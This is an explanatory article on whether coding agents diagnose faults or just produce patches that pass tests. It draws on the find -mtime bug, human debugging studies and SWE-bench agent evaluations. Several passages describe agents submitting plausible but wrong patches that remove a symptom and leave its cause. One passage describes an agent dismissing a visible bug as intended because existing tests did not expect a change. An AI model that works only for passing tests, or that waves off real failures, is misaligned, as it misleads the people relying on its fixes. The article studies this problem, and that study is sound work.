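# Can coding agents learn to debug by testing hypotheses instead of producing patches that merely pass tests?

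## What is the difference between diagnosing a fault and finding a patch that passes?

Debugging means finding out why a program behaves wrongly and changing it so that it behaves as intended. It starts from a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone observes, such as a crash or an incorrect total. The fault is the code that causes the failure, and it may be in a different function or file from the one where the failure appears. A patch is a set of edits to the code. Programmers check a patch by running a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

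Language models now do much of the work of debugging as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they submit a patch. Like a person, an agent can find the cause of a failure and fix it, or change the code until the tests pass. Both approaches often lead to the same edit, but when they don't, the test results may not show the difference. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) takes the term from older work on automatic program repair. A correct patch produces the intended behaviour, including on inputs that the available tests don't cover.

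### The find -mtime bug

The Unix program `find` lists files that meet conditions the user types, and its `-mtime` condition selects files by age. Under the standard's rule, quoted in a comment in GNU's mailing-list archive (2005), a file's age is the time since it last changed, rounded down to whole days. By that measure, `-mtime 2` selects files exactly two days old, `-mtime -2` selects younger files, and `-mtime +2` selects older ones.

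In May 2007, version 4.3.6 of `find` broke this rule. A user, Roderich Schupp, had four files dated 25 to 28 May and ran the program at 00:30 on 29 May. With `-mtime -2`, it should have listed the files of 27 and 28 May, but it listed only the file of 26 May, which was exactly two days old. `-mtime +2` and `-mtime 2` gave the same list, which is correct only for `-mtime 2`. Version 4.3.5 had worked. Andreas Metzler (2007) confirmed all this and reported it to the developers as *find -mtime [+-n] is broken*.

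Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, later gave a simplified version of the bug to professional programmers and merged their explanations into one diagnosis. The fault concerns a pointer, a variable that holds a position in memory, in this case a position in the text the user typed. A function named `get_comp_type` looks at the character there. If it finds a minus sign, it records "less than" and moves the pointer one character along, past the sign. If it finds a plus sign, it records "more than" and also moves the pointer. For anything else it records "exactly" and leaves the pointer alone. The code that handles `-mtime` calls this function once, to preview the kind of comparison, and then hands the same pointer to a second function, which calls `get_comp_type` again:

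```c
get_comp_type(&timearg, &comp);        /* reads "-2", leaves timearg at "2" */
get_relative_timestamp(timearg, ...);  /* calls get_comp_type again, on "2" */
```

By the second call the sign is behind the pointer. The function finds "2" and records "exactly two".

### Debugging by hypothesis

Nobody had that explanation on the day of the report. The procedure for getting from the symptom to the explanation has its standard account in Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of the textbook *Why Programs Fail*. Zeller's advice is to treat a failing program as a natural phenomenon, because the programmer's own model of it has just turned out to be wrong. The programmer observes the failure, invents a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observations, derives a prediction and tests it. If the prediction holds, the programmer refines the hypothesis; if not, the programmer looks for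 another. With the repair and its aftermath added, the procedure has seven steps, and for `find` they look like this:

1. **Reproduce.** Create files one, two and three days old and run `find` with `-mtime -2`. The two-day-old file appears, so the failure is there to study.
2. **Hypothesise.** The first call to `get_comp_type` moves the pointer past the minus sign, and the second call never sees the sign.
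3. **Predict.** If so, the text at the pointer just before the second call is "2".
4. **Observe.** Print that text, or stop the program there with a debugger. If "-2" appears, the hypothesis is wrong.
5. **Revise.** After a failed prediction, find a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far, including the new result. After a successful one, make the hypothesis more exact until nothing is left to refine.
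6. **Repair.** Give the first call a copy of the pointer, so that the original stays on the sign.
7. **Re-check.** Run the reproduction again, then other inputs that the diagnosis puts in doubt, then the existing tests.

A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. According to the course notes in UC San Diego's *CSE 15L, Spring 2010* (2010), a prediction follows logically from its hypothesis, so a false prediction means a false hypothesis. Schupp's report already rules out one hypothesis, that `find` was miscalculating the age of files. If it had been, plain `2` would also have listed the wrong files, but it listed the right one.

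A successful prediction settles less, since rival hypotheses may share it. Perhaps `get_comp_type` simply fails to recognise signs. That too would make `-2`, `+2` and `2` behave alike, so every line of Schupp's report fits it as well as it fits the moved pointer. What separates the two is the value that the first call records. It is "less than" if the function recognises the sign, and the code shows that it does. (Reading code counts as evidence here. Zeller lists deduction from the source, with no run at all, among the ways to learn about a program, next to observing one run and experimenting over several.)

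In Zeller's worked example, a small program should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that the fault lies inside the sorting function, which implies that the function receives the correct data, two numbers and a count of two. A debugger shows that it receives three numbers, the third a stray zero, and a count of three. This refutes the hypothesis, and the search moves to the code that calls the function. Changing the count to two by hand during a run corrects the output, and so does the corresponding edit in the caller. Zeller calls the end product a diagnosis, a theory that explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and predicts later ones. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable event could refute it.

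### Two patches that pass

The repair in step 6 is one of several correct patches that Böhme and colleagues describe. They also describe an incorrect one, which puts the pointer back only when the first call has recorded "less than" (`COMP_LT` in the code):

```c
/* correct: the first call moves only a copy */
const char *copy = timearg;
get_comp_type(&copy, &comp);

/* incorrect: puts the pointer back for "less than" alone */
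const char *start = timearg;
get_comp_type(&timearg, &comp);
if (comp == COMP_LT) timearg = start;
```

What matters is how the second call to `get_comp_type` reads the user's argument in each version.

| The user types | Faulty code | Incorrect patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-2` | exactly 2 | less than 2 | less than 2 |
| `2` | exactly 2 | exactly 2 | exactly 2 |
| `+2` | exactly 2 | exactly 2 | more than 2 |

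The test that came with the bug report runs `find` only with `-2`. It fails on the faulty code and passes with either patch, so both patches are plausible. Böhme and colleagues had to write another test, for `+n`, to tell the patches apart.

More tests narrow this gap but do not close it. For any finite test suite, a correct program can be changed to give a wrong answer on one untested input and still pass every test. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to testing as a standard of correctness, and reports that about a quarter of the test-passing patches it examined were flawed. Comparing a patch with the developers' own repair, the reference patch, does not always show whether it is correct either, because a correct patch can take a different approach. For the `find` bug, an automatic repair tool produced a correct patch that goes back to the original command-line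 argument for the second call, whereas the reference patch saves the pointer and restores it.

A diagnosis cannot close the gap either, but it tells the programmer which untested inputs to worry about. `get_comp_type` moves the pointer the same way for a plus sign as for a minus sign. A programmer who understands this will expect `+2` to be broken too and will try it before calling the repair finished, while one who has only looked for an edit that makes the failing test pass has no particular reason to try it. That is a pity, because Schupp's report explicitly mentions the `+n` form.

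The developers' patch restores the pointer whatever the sign, and a comment in Debian's *parser.c* still explains why. James Youngman (2007) marked the bug as fixed two days after Metzler's report. On 1 June a Gentoo Linux user, RB (2007), in *sys-apps/findutils-4.3.6 (~x86) has upstream bug with -mtime*, tried the patch with all three forms, pasted the output and wrote "Looks good to me". Yet the output lists one file, named 20070530, under both `-mtime 1` and `-mtime -1`, and no file can be both exactly one day old and less than one day old. Nine days later, and one day after the release of version 4.3.7, Metzler reported that `-mtime -2` includes files that are exactly two days old (archive of GNU's *bug-findutils*, 2007). Youngman (2007), in *-mtime -2 includes -mtime 2*, dated this problem back to version 4.3.3, before the pointer fault existed. RB's output very probably showed this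 second fault already. RB's comment was an interpretation of the output, in the sense used by the San Diego notes, which class "The program printed 42" as an observation and "The program worked" as an interpretation.

The developers' first patch was correct by the standard of Böhme and colleagues, who require that a patch introduce no new errors and leave no test that fails because of the same error. The second fault was a different error. Zeller similarly cautions in his sorting example that removing the cause of one failure does not show that the program is free of others.

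### Coding agents and how SWE-bench grades them

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model's commands. The model reads the task and writes a command, for instance to search the code for `get_comp_type`. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. This repeats until the model submits its edits as a patch. The trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, commands, outputs and edits in a run. Execution feedback is the part that comes from running code, such as error messages, test results and printed values. An agent therefore has the means to carry out every step of the procedure above. It can create three dated files, run `find`, insert a print statement and read the result.

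Most research on such agents measures them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. Each task begins with a GitHub issue (a problem report) that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole body of code) as it stood before the repair, but does not see the tests that will decide the result. Some of these hidden tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, which shows that the reported problem is gone. The others pass on the old code and must keep passing, which guards against damage elsewhere. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that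 a partial repair therefore scores the same as no valid patch.

In a small pilot reported in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the agent Claude Code resolved one of five tasks. Two of the failed patches broke nothing but missed the change that the issue required. Of the other two, one broke five tests that had passed before and the other broke seven.

This grade establishes only that a patch is plausible. If the `find` bug were a task and the hidden tests tried only `-2`, the incorrect patch would count as a full success. Wang and colleagues give a case from the benchmark, in the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were plain integers. The check for imaginary coordinates relied on a function whose unevaluated result counted as "true" whatever the input. The developers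 changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is nonzero. An agent's patch left the cause in place and skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The crash disappeared and the hidden tests passed, but the library would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate in that mode.

Developers use grades like this to train agents as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Each attempt gets a score called the reward, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. If the tests include only `-2`, the two `find` patches get the same reward.

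### What would count as having learned to debug

A resolved task does not show how the agent reached its patch, so evidence of diagnosis has to come from the agent's trajectory and from the choice of tasks.

The first test of whether an agent is debugging is whether what it does next depends on what it has observed. Suppose an agent suspects that the pointer has moved, prints the text at the pointer and sees "-2". If it is debugging, it drops the idea and looks elsewhere. If it would have made the same edit whatever the printout showed, the hypothesis played no part in the repair, however well the agent worded it. An agent can pass this test without writing its hypotheses down. Zeller lets programmers solve simple problems by thinking hard, and recommends the written, formal procedure once ten minutes of that have failed.

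Its checks must also be able to fail. A reproduction test should fail on the faulty code and pass after the repair, so it is worthless if it passes on the faulty code too. A test that an agent writes to check its own patch can be weak in a less obvious way. If it tries only `-2`, it would catch a patch that does nothing, but not the patch that doesn't handle `+2`. So we need to know which wrong patch each test would expose, as well as how many tests the agent runs.

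Finally, the skill has to carry over to code that the model has not seen in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the reference patch, or details of the problem text, for some of them. Given a one-line hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact repair for a login function in the web framework Django. A model that remembers a repair can pass the tests without diagnosing the fault. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason and because many of its tests reject correct patches. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A fair trial would use repositories, and ideally kinds of fault, that were absent from the training data. It would also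 test the model on the same tasks before and after it is trained to debug, to check that it did not already have the skill.

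## How do expert programmers locate and verify faults?

Researchers studied how people debug long before coding agents existed, usually by asking programmers to think aloud while they worked. Like an agent's trajectory, the resulting transcript is an incomplete record of the reasoning, because people don't say everything they think. These studies support much of the textbook procedure. Skilled programmers spend most of their time looking for the cause of a failure, and they revise their ideas based on what they find. But they rarely state a hypothesis in the form Zeller recommends, and they are better at explaining faults than at repairing them correctly.

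### Finding the cause takes most of the time

Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, watched seven software engineers debug over video calls. Six worked on company code and one on a personal project. Li and Coblenz then analysed recordings of five professional developers who stream their programming online. The 12 people spent about 11 hours on 17 tasks. The shortest tasks, including fixing a dropdown menu that did not reset, took ten minutes. The longest, a deadlock in an operating-system kernel, took almost two and a half hours.

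On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% building a mental model of it (a working idea of what the program does and where it goes wrong), 13% writing a fix and 18% validating the fix. The average task took 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking, and in 9 of the 17 tasks the developer tried a fix and then went back to investigating.

Programmers also report spending longer, on average, locating faults than fixing them. In the study by Böhme and colleagues, programmers who debugged `find` and a similar program reported an average of 32 minutes for diagnosing a fault and 16 for patching it. Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, asked 102 programmers about the fault they had fixed most recently. Locating it took 4.4 hours on average and fixing it took 2.1. The median was one hour for both, so a minority of very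 slow searches must account for the difference. The seven memory faults in the survey took an average of nearly 25 hours each to locate. Of the respondents, 39% called their fault easy to locate and 68% called it easy to fix. Most of them were former fellow students of the researchers, so they may not be typical. But Katz and Anderson (1987) found much the same among students debugging small Lisp programs, who could usually repair a bug once they had located it.

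### How skilled programmers search

*Expertise in debugging computer programs* (Vessey, 1985) is the classic comparison of better and worse debuggers. Sixteen programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane thought aloud as they looked for one fault in a COBOL business program. They had a program listing, some input data, and the correct and incorrect output. They could not run anything, according to Vessey's companion paper, *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs* (1985).

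The program prints sales grouped by branch, salesperson and customer, and each number should appear only on the first line of its group. When the branch changes, the program sets a flag to "YES". If the flag is "YES", the printing module prints the numbers and resets the flag to "NO". In one version of the task, Vessey deleted the reset instruction, so after the first change of branch the flag stayed at "YES" and the program printed all three numbers on every line. The other version had the same fault in the customer flag.

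The most common hypothesis that Vessey recorded, accounting for nine of the 19, was that the program failed to clear the output line before filling in the next one. This was wrong, because that fault would make numbers repeat from the top of the report, and the first part of the report was correct. Anyone could have rejected the hypothesis without running the program, by working out what output it implied and looking at the printout. According to Vessey, the people who proposed it tended to search the listing for the instruction they believed was missing, instead of asking what the output would look like without it. Four of the eight wrong repairs in the study were attempts to clear all or part of the line.

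The programmers Vessey classed as experts were less committed to their guesses than the others, though their first guesses were no better. Only one of the 16 programmers ever proposed the flag as a hypothesis, and most of the rest found the fault by reading until they came to it. The experts let the structure of the program emerge as they read and placed the symptoms within it. Four of the eight novices settled on an early hypothesis and then failed either to understand the program or to evaluate their proposed change. Working from a paper listing, two of these four kept changing the program and left the researcher to accept or reject each change, which resembles editing until the tests pass.

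Vessey assigned the label "expert" afterwards, to the eight of the 16 programmers who worked most smoothly. They switched between activities less often, went back to the problem less often and jumped around the listing less. This grouping matched the managers' own ratings for only 10 of the 16, but it predicted performance better than those ratings did. The experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average and the novices 28 minutes, and all five people who made wrong repairs were novices. But nobody in the study had more than 40 months' experience, and the fastest person had been a working programmer for two weeks. So the study links efficient debugging to loosely held hypotheses, but it gives no evidence that programmers learn either from experience.

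*Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999) describes four professionals working on systems of at least 40,000 lines. The two whose sessions it traces in detail readily dropped doubtful hypotheses in the area they knew well, whether the programming language or the application, and held on to them longer outside it. This offers some support for Vessey's pattern in larger programs, but from only two people.

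Vessey's experts also built up a picture of the whole program, and here the newer evidence points the other way. The developers whom Li and Coblenz watched tried to learn as little of the code as the fix required. The engineer with the kernel deadlock faced more than a million lines and reported knowing less than 5% of them. This engineer spent 52 minutes finding out which change had introduced the fault, 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes and 13 minutes reproducing the failure at a different scope, and never opened a file to read a full implementation. Part of the search used `git bisect`, a tool that tests a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeats this on whichever half must contain the offending change. (It eventually turned out that the latest version already contained a fix.)

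Program size probably explains most of this disagreement. A person can read a short COBOL program in 15 minutes, but nobody reads an entire kernel to fix one deadlock. However, Vans and colleagues cite earlier work in which programmers who systematically read a program modified it more successfully than those who read only what they seemed to need. They add that systematic reading is unrealistic for large systems.

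Where programmers start depends on the failure. Böhme and colleagues found that participants reasoned backwards from the failure in 55 of 137 responses about crashes, since the place where a program crashes is usually a good starting point. For infinite loops, which have no last step to start from, they most often followed the execution forwards (26 of 45 responses). Some altered the failing input until it passed and compared the two runs, much as Schupp did with the three forms of `-mtime`. Relying on a patch they had seen before was the rarest strategy, though these participants were new to the code. Li and Coblenz often saw developers work in both directions during one task. Several worked backwards from the symptom to find the right file, then read forwards through the suspect function line by line.

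### What a correct hypothesis is worth

Early guesses are often wrong, so Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, tested how much a correct one helps. Their 20 participants came from a graduate software engineering course and had between zero and 20 years of industry experience, with a median of two. Each participant debugged three small web programs taken from Stack Overflow. The fault in each program was a misuse of a library or browser function.

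The experiment separated guessing from testing. For the first seven minutes, participants could run the program but not see its code. For the next ten, they could read the code and documentation but not run anything. For the last 20, they could edit and run the program. They wrote down their hypotheses at every stage. They did one of the three tasks unaided, one with two possible fault locations, and one with two possible hypotheses and instructions for testing them. The first item in each pair was always the wrong one.

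By the end of the 20 unaided sessions, participants had written only 38 hypotheses, a median of two per fault, and 39% were correct. In the first stage, when they had only the program's behaviour to work from, 3 of 27 were correct. Reading the code raised the share to about a quarter, and running and editing it raised the share to 39%. Alaboudi and LaToza estimate that, over all 60 sessions, participants who had a correct hypothesis before they could edit the code were about five times as likely to succeed. Even so, participants in six of the 20 failed sessions had a correct hypothesis at that point. One participant understood that a function returned a list of page elements rather than a single element, but then edited an irrelevant part of the code.

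The offered hypotheses helped and the offered locations did not, or not measurably:

| What participants received | Sessions that ended in a fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 20 |
| Two possible fault locations | 13 of 20 |
| Two possible hypotheses | 16 of 20 |

Alaboudi and LaToza report that 80% of participants who received hypotheses succeeded, compared with 55% of those who received no help. After adjustment for experience, knowledge and task, the odds of success were six times as high with hypotheses.

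The design also favoured hypotheses over locations. The programs were 36 to 45 lines long, so pointing at a line saved little searching. The correct hypotheses came from accepted answers on Stack Overflow, and some included most of the repair. For one program, the hypothesis was that the code had not bound a variable for a callback, and the accompanying advice showed the command that binds it. The experiment shows that a good diagnosis helps people who lack one. It does not show whether they would do better by generating and testing their own hypotheses. As Alaboudi and LaToza acknowledge, it also does not show that locations are useless in a large codebase.

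Their preliminary observations show how much can depend on the source of a hypothesis. A developer live-streaming his work on a face-detection program got an "undefined reference" compiler error. He spent about 20 minutes trying explanations from Stack Overflow, including typing errors and the choice of compiler. Then two viewers suggested that he had not linked an external library correctly, and a three-word search on that idea led him to the fix.

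### Do experts really test hypotheses?

Li and Coblenz report that none of their 12 developers articulated a formal hypothesis. The developers voiced casual thoughts about what might be wrong, often too vague to test or too numerous to test one by one, and refined them as information came in. Vans and colleagues counted something different, and their four professionals produced 206 hypotheses in sessions of about two hours each. That difference may explain why Li and Coblenz's finding appears to contradict both that result and the textbook.

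| Study | What counted as a hypothesis | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Vessey | a stated idea about the cause of the error | 19 from 16 programmers |
| Vans and colleagues | any conjecture about what code does, how it works or why it exists | 206 from 4 programmers |
| Alaboudi and LaToza | a possible cause, written down on request | 38 in 20 unaided sessions |
| Li and Coblenz | a formal, testable statement | none in 17 tasks |

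A guess about what a variable is for counts as a hypothesis only in the second row. By Vans and colleagues' categories, only about 36 of their 206 hypotheses concerned the error itself, its location or the correctness of the code. Their programmers confirmed 83 hypotheses, saw 30 fail and abandoned 93, often by never mentioning them again. Most of these hypotheses were disposable, which is close to what Li and Coblenz saw.

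Li and Coblenz suggest that the findings also conflict because researchers use different methods. Developers in interviews tend to say that they form and test hypotheses, while researchers who watch developers more often see them reading code and tracing its execution. For example, Weber, Siegmund and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Debugging as Episodes*, observed 12 professionals debugging the same performance problem. The researchers counted 79 fifteen-second intervals of stating and testing a hypothesis and 832 of inspecting source code, according to Li and Coblenz.

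This explanation is incomplete. Counting intervals will make hypothesis testing look rare, because forming an idea takes a moment and the reading that checks it can take an hour. Some observers also did see developers testing hypotheses. *Studying the advancement in debugging practice of professional software developers* (Perscheid, Siegmund and colleagues, 2016) followed eight developers at four German companies. Li and Coblenz class this evidence as interviews, but Böhme and colleagues describe think-aloud sessions during normal work, in which all eight developers formed hypotheses in their heads and ran simple experiments to check them. None of the eight had formal training in debugging.

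Li and Coblenz's own transcripts also contain something very like an experiment. One of the streamers, trying to find out why an icon misbehaved, said "I guess we are saying that the icon is not set here?" and set a breakpoint, which makes a debugger stop the program at a chosen line. The program stopped, the list contained icons, and the streamer looked elsewhere. The remark is too casual for a textbook, but it names a possible cause, and the breakpoint could have confirmed it or ruled it out. The prediction was implicit in the choice of where to stop. (This streamer had still not solved the problem after almost two hours, so a sound method did not guarantee success.)

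Other developers departed from the textbook. One web developer listed four possible causes of a fault, including a conflict between components and a problem in the server's parser, but tested none of them at first, "just to try to not to jump to conclusions". Instead of using these guesses to decide where to look, the developer followed the program's structure layer by layer, from the page the user sees towards the server, and eventually traced the fault to one operator in the code. `git bisect` goes further, since it locates the change that introduced a fault without any theory of how the fault works.

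Professionals therefore debug less formally than the textbook describes. But "vague speculation" is too harsh a description, because in most of these cases they checked their ideas against the running program or its code and changed course when an idea failed. The streamer with the icon and the engineer running `git bisect` both used each result to choose the next step. These studies don't show whether the formal version would work better for professionals, because none of them assigned some programmers to use it and others to work as they pleased.

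### Most diagnoses were right, but many patches were wrong

Böhme and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well experts repair faults. They gave 11 professional programmers and one researcher 27 real faults from `find` and the text-search program `grep`. For each fault, participants received a short bug report, the source code and a test that failed because of the fault. They worked remotely using their own tools, with a suggested limit of about 45 minutes per fault. The participants were skilled. In a pilot, students who rated themselves advanced or expert in C fixed about one fault each in a working day, while one professional fixed all 27 in 21.5 hours.

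On average, 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of a fault, and those who disagreed were noticeably less confident. For most of the faults, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same location as part of the explanation. A typical diagnosis referred to about ten statements spread over three or four places in the code.

The patches were worse than the diagnoses. Of the 290 submitted patches, 282 (97%) were plausible, meaning they passed the test that had failed. Two of the researchers reviewed all the patches and judged 182 (63%) to be correct, so more than a third of the plausible patches were wrong.

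| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked before | 60 |
| Repaired the fault only in part | 22 |
| Removed the symptom and left the cause | 19 |
| Changed something off limits, such as an outside library | 7 |

Many of the wrong patches must have come from people who had diagnosed the fault correctly, since about 85% of the diagnoses were right but only 63% of the patches were. Only 19 of the 108 wrong patches merely treated a symptom. The `-mtime` patch that omitted the plus sign is one of the 22 partial repairs, where a fuller diagnosis might have helped. The largest group damaged behaviour that the bug report did not mention. A programmer who understands exactly why `find` misreads an argument may still not know which other parts of the program rely on the function that reads it.

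The participants probably looked worse in the study than they would in their jobs, because they had never seen the code before, were working against a time limit, and would not face later complaints about their patches. Böhme and colleagues think that more time might have produced more correct patches. Even so, the participants were paid professionals with a large set of existing tests available, and they almost always met the task's explicit requirement to make the failing test pass.

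The questionnaire asked participants how they had made sure that each fix was good, but the paper doesn't analyse the answers. In Li and Coblenz's study, developers who had made a fix tried to reproduce the original failure again, and considered the fix's risks, style and design. They ran tests or benchmarks at some point in only 4 of the 17 tasks. Many were working on web pages, where the natural check is to repeat the action that failed, such as clicking a button. This shows whether the reported failure has gone away, but little else. Li and Coblenz report no independent review of the finished fixes, so the number of wrong fixes is unknown.

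Checking a suspected fault can be harder than finding it. One of Vessey's programmers identified the fault after 13.5 minutes, then spent another 25 convincing himself that he was right, because he had not yet worked out how the program functioned. Two others who found the fault early also had to develop an understanding of the program before they were satisfied. A programmer can stumble on the faulty line with very little understanding of the program, but needs much more to judge that changing the line is safe.

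### What to expect of an agent

Professionals mostly don't spell out their hypotheses, so an agent doesn't need to either, as long as its next step depends on what it has just observed, whether that is a printed value or a failed fix. When a fix fails, the agent should reconsider what caused the original failure, as programmers did in more than half of the tasks Li and Coblenz observed, rather than try another variation on the same edit, as Vessey's weaker programmers did.

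A coding agent should also reproduce the failure before changing anything, and rerun the same steps afterwards. This habit has the broadest support. In the survey by Hirsch and Hofer, programmers skipped reproduction for only 5% of faults, either because a log or error trace already made the fault obvious or because they could not reproduce the failure.

The amount an agent reads and the time it spends investigating are poor measures of how well it debugs. The 57% that Li and Coblenz measured is an average over very different tasks. One developer in their study fixed a simple fault immediately after reading a single function. Another recognised a packaging error from past experience and found the solution with a web search. An agent that goes straight to a familiar fault may be doing what an expert would do, provided it then checks the result.

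Human practice sets too low a standard for that final check. The professionals in the study by Böhme and colleagues made the failing test pass but were still wrong more than a third of the time, most often because they had broken something else. An agent should find out what else uses the code it changed and run that too, along with inputs close to the reported one. This is easier for agents than for people, because agents can run another hundred inputs with very little effort.

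## What do coding agents do when they repair a bug?

Coding agents go through much the same stages as human programmers. They read code, usually reproduce the failure, edit a file and run some checks. Without a bug report, agents often never notice the failure. When they have a report, weaker models tend to fail because they don't find the right file. When stronger models fail, they have usually found the file but made the wrong change.

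### How researchers read an agent's run

One run can contain dozens of commands, so researchers first sort them into stages. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) applied fixed rules to 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The rules count a search as locating code, an edit as patching and a test run as validation. They also mark edits that caused syntax errors and tests that failed. The agents combined 14 language models with eight harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands.

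Two runs on the same Django task were similar in length but went through different stages. The bug made a number-formatting function lose precision, and the repair takes one line. Both agents used a harness called SWE-agent. Claude 4 Sonnet resolved the task in 37 actions. It looked through the code, reproduced the failure, made one edit and ran several checks. GPT-4 took 36 actions and did not resolve the task. It found the right file but then edited the code over and over, causing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

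Labels like these record what an agent did but not why. A rule that recognises print statements can't distinguish an agent that is testing an idea from one that has already settled on its edit. Even a textbook sequence of stages is weak evidence that an agent is testing ideas, because it may be following instructions. SWE-agent's standard instructions are to read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, rerun the script and think about edge cases.

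Other researchers study the reasoning that the model writes before each command, often with a second language model as the judge. The judge can be wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* that the reasoning is also not always a faithful account of what produced the edit. They could study only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because companies typically hide the full reasoning of their commercial models.

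### Noticing and reproducing the failure

On SWE-bench, agents have to work out how to trigger the failure themselves. Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that SWE-bench supplies only the issue, while Defects4J, an older benchmark of Java bugs, supplies tests that expose each bug. SWE-bench agents are therefore closer to a developer's normal situation, and have a harder task than the programmers in Böhme and colleagues' study, who received a failing test.

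SWE-bench provides agents with a working installation of each project. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GitTaskBench, a benchmark where agents must set up the environment themselves, they failed to do so in 65% of cases, before they had started on the issue.

Reproducing a failure does not guarantee a good diagnosis. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, using runs from October 2024 to August 2025. In one Django issue, fields with a fixed list of choices returned values of an unexpected type. OpenHands and SWE-agent both reproduced the problem but failed to fix it. SWE-agent tried to change how Django stores the choices when it creates the class, and OpenHands altered database queries and validation. Prometheus solved the task mainly by changing how the choices convert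 to text. On another task, Prometheus could not reproduce the failure but worked out the cause by reading the code. It then hit a limit while looking up how the program handles its settings, and never wrote a patch.

Agents do much worse when nobody has reported the bug. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWEeper-Bench*, built 200 tasks from real bugs in 200 web applications. The agent gets the code, the running application and a request that names only an area, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." It has to discover what is wrong. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each run and judged how far the agent got before its edit, using a description based on the developers' repair. Another agent then tried out the repaired application in a browser. Averaged over 14 agents, the results were:

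| Stage reached | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% |
| Passed the test for the bug | 41.0% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

More than half of the runs went wrong before the agent made its edit, and only 3% failed after the agent had found the cause. The main difficulty was noticing the bug. Of the runs that identified the faulty behaviour, nearly 90% went on to identify the cause.

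An agent can see a failure and dismiss it. In Focalboard, a project-board tool, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar, but it doesn't. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents on this task, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended because the existing tests did not expect the sidebar to change. People make this kind of mistake too, as the Gentoo user did with the output of the patched `find`.

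Yao and colleagues also gave five of the agents a description of the bug and the expected behaviour. All five then passed at least 96% of the tasks, up from between 35% and 51.5%. They conclude that the agents' difficulty lies in producing the bug report rather than acting on it. However, the one description they print nearly states the diagnosis. It asks that sharing a board also add it to the new member's default sidebar category, and the root cause is that sharing a board does not do this. A real user would probably have written that a shared board was missing. If the other descriptions are similar, these pass rates partly measure how well agents use a correct hypothesis. A correct hypothesis also helped the people in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment.

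Agents also rarely use an application the way its users do unless someone tells them to. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. They read code, ran shell commands and sent web requests instead. GLM's pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, and Luna's from 42% to 39.5%. The web developers whom Li and Coblenz watched treated repeating the user's click as the obvious check.

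### Finding the code

Given a bug report, agents usually find the right file, even in runs that fail. In the study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, 59% to 67% of failed patches on SWE-bench Verified changed every file that the reference patch changed, as did 73% to 81% of those on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. For successful patches, the figure was above 90% on both. There is often only one file to find. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 13.3 lines in 1.2 files, compared with 361 lines in 5.4 files for a selection of 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

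Weaker models still have trouble at this stage. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified. For each unresolved task, GPT-5.5 judged which stage went wrong first. The last four columns are percentages of unresolved tasks.

| Model | Unresolved (of 500) | Wrong file | Wrong lines | Wrong patch | Poor verification |
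|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3 | 9.1 | 32.4 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3 | 8.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 64.9 | 7.0 |
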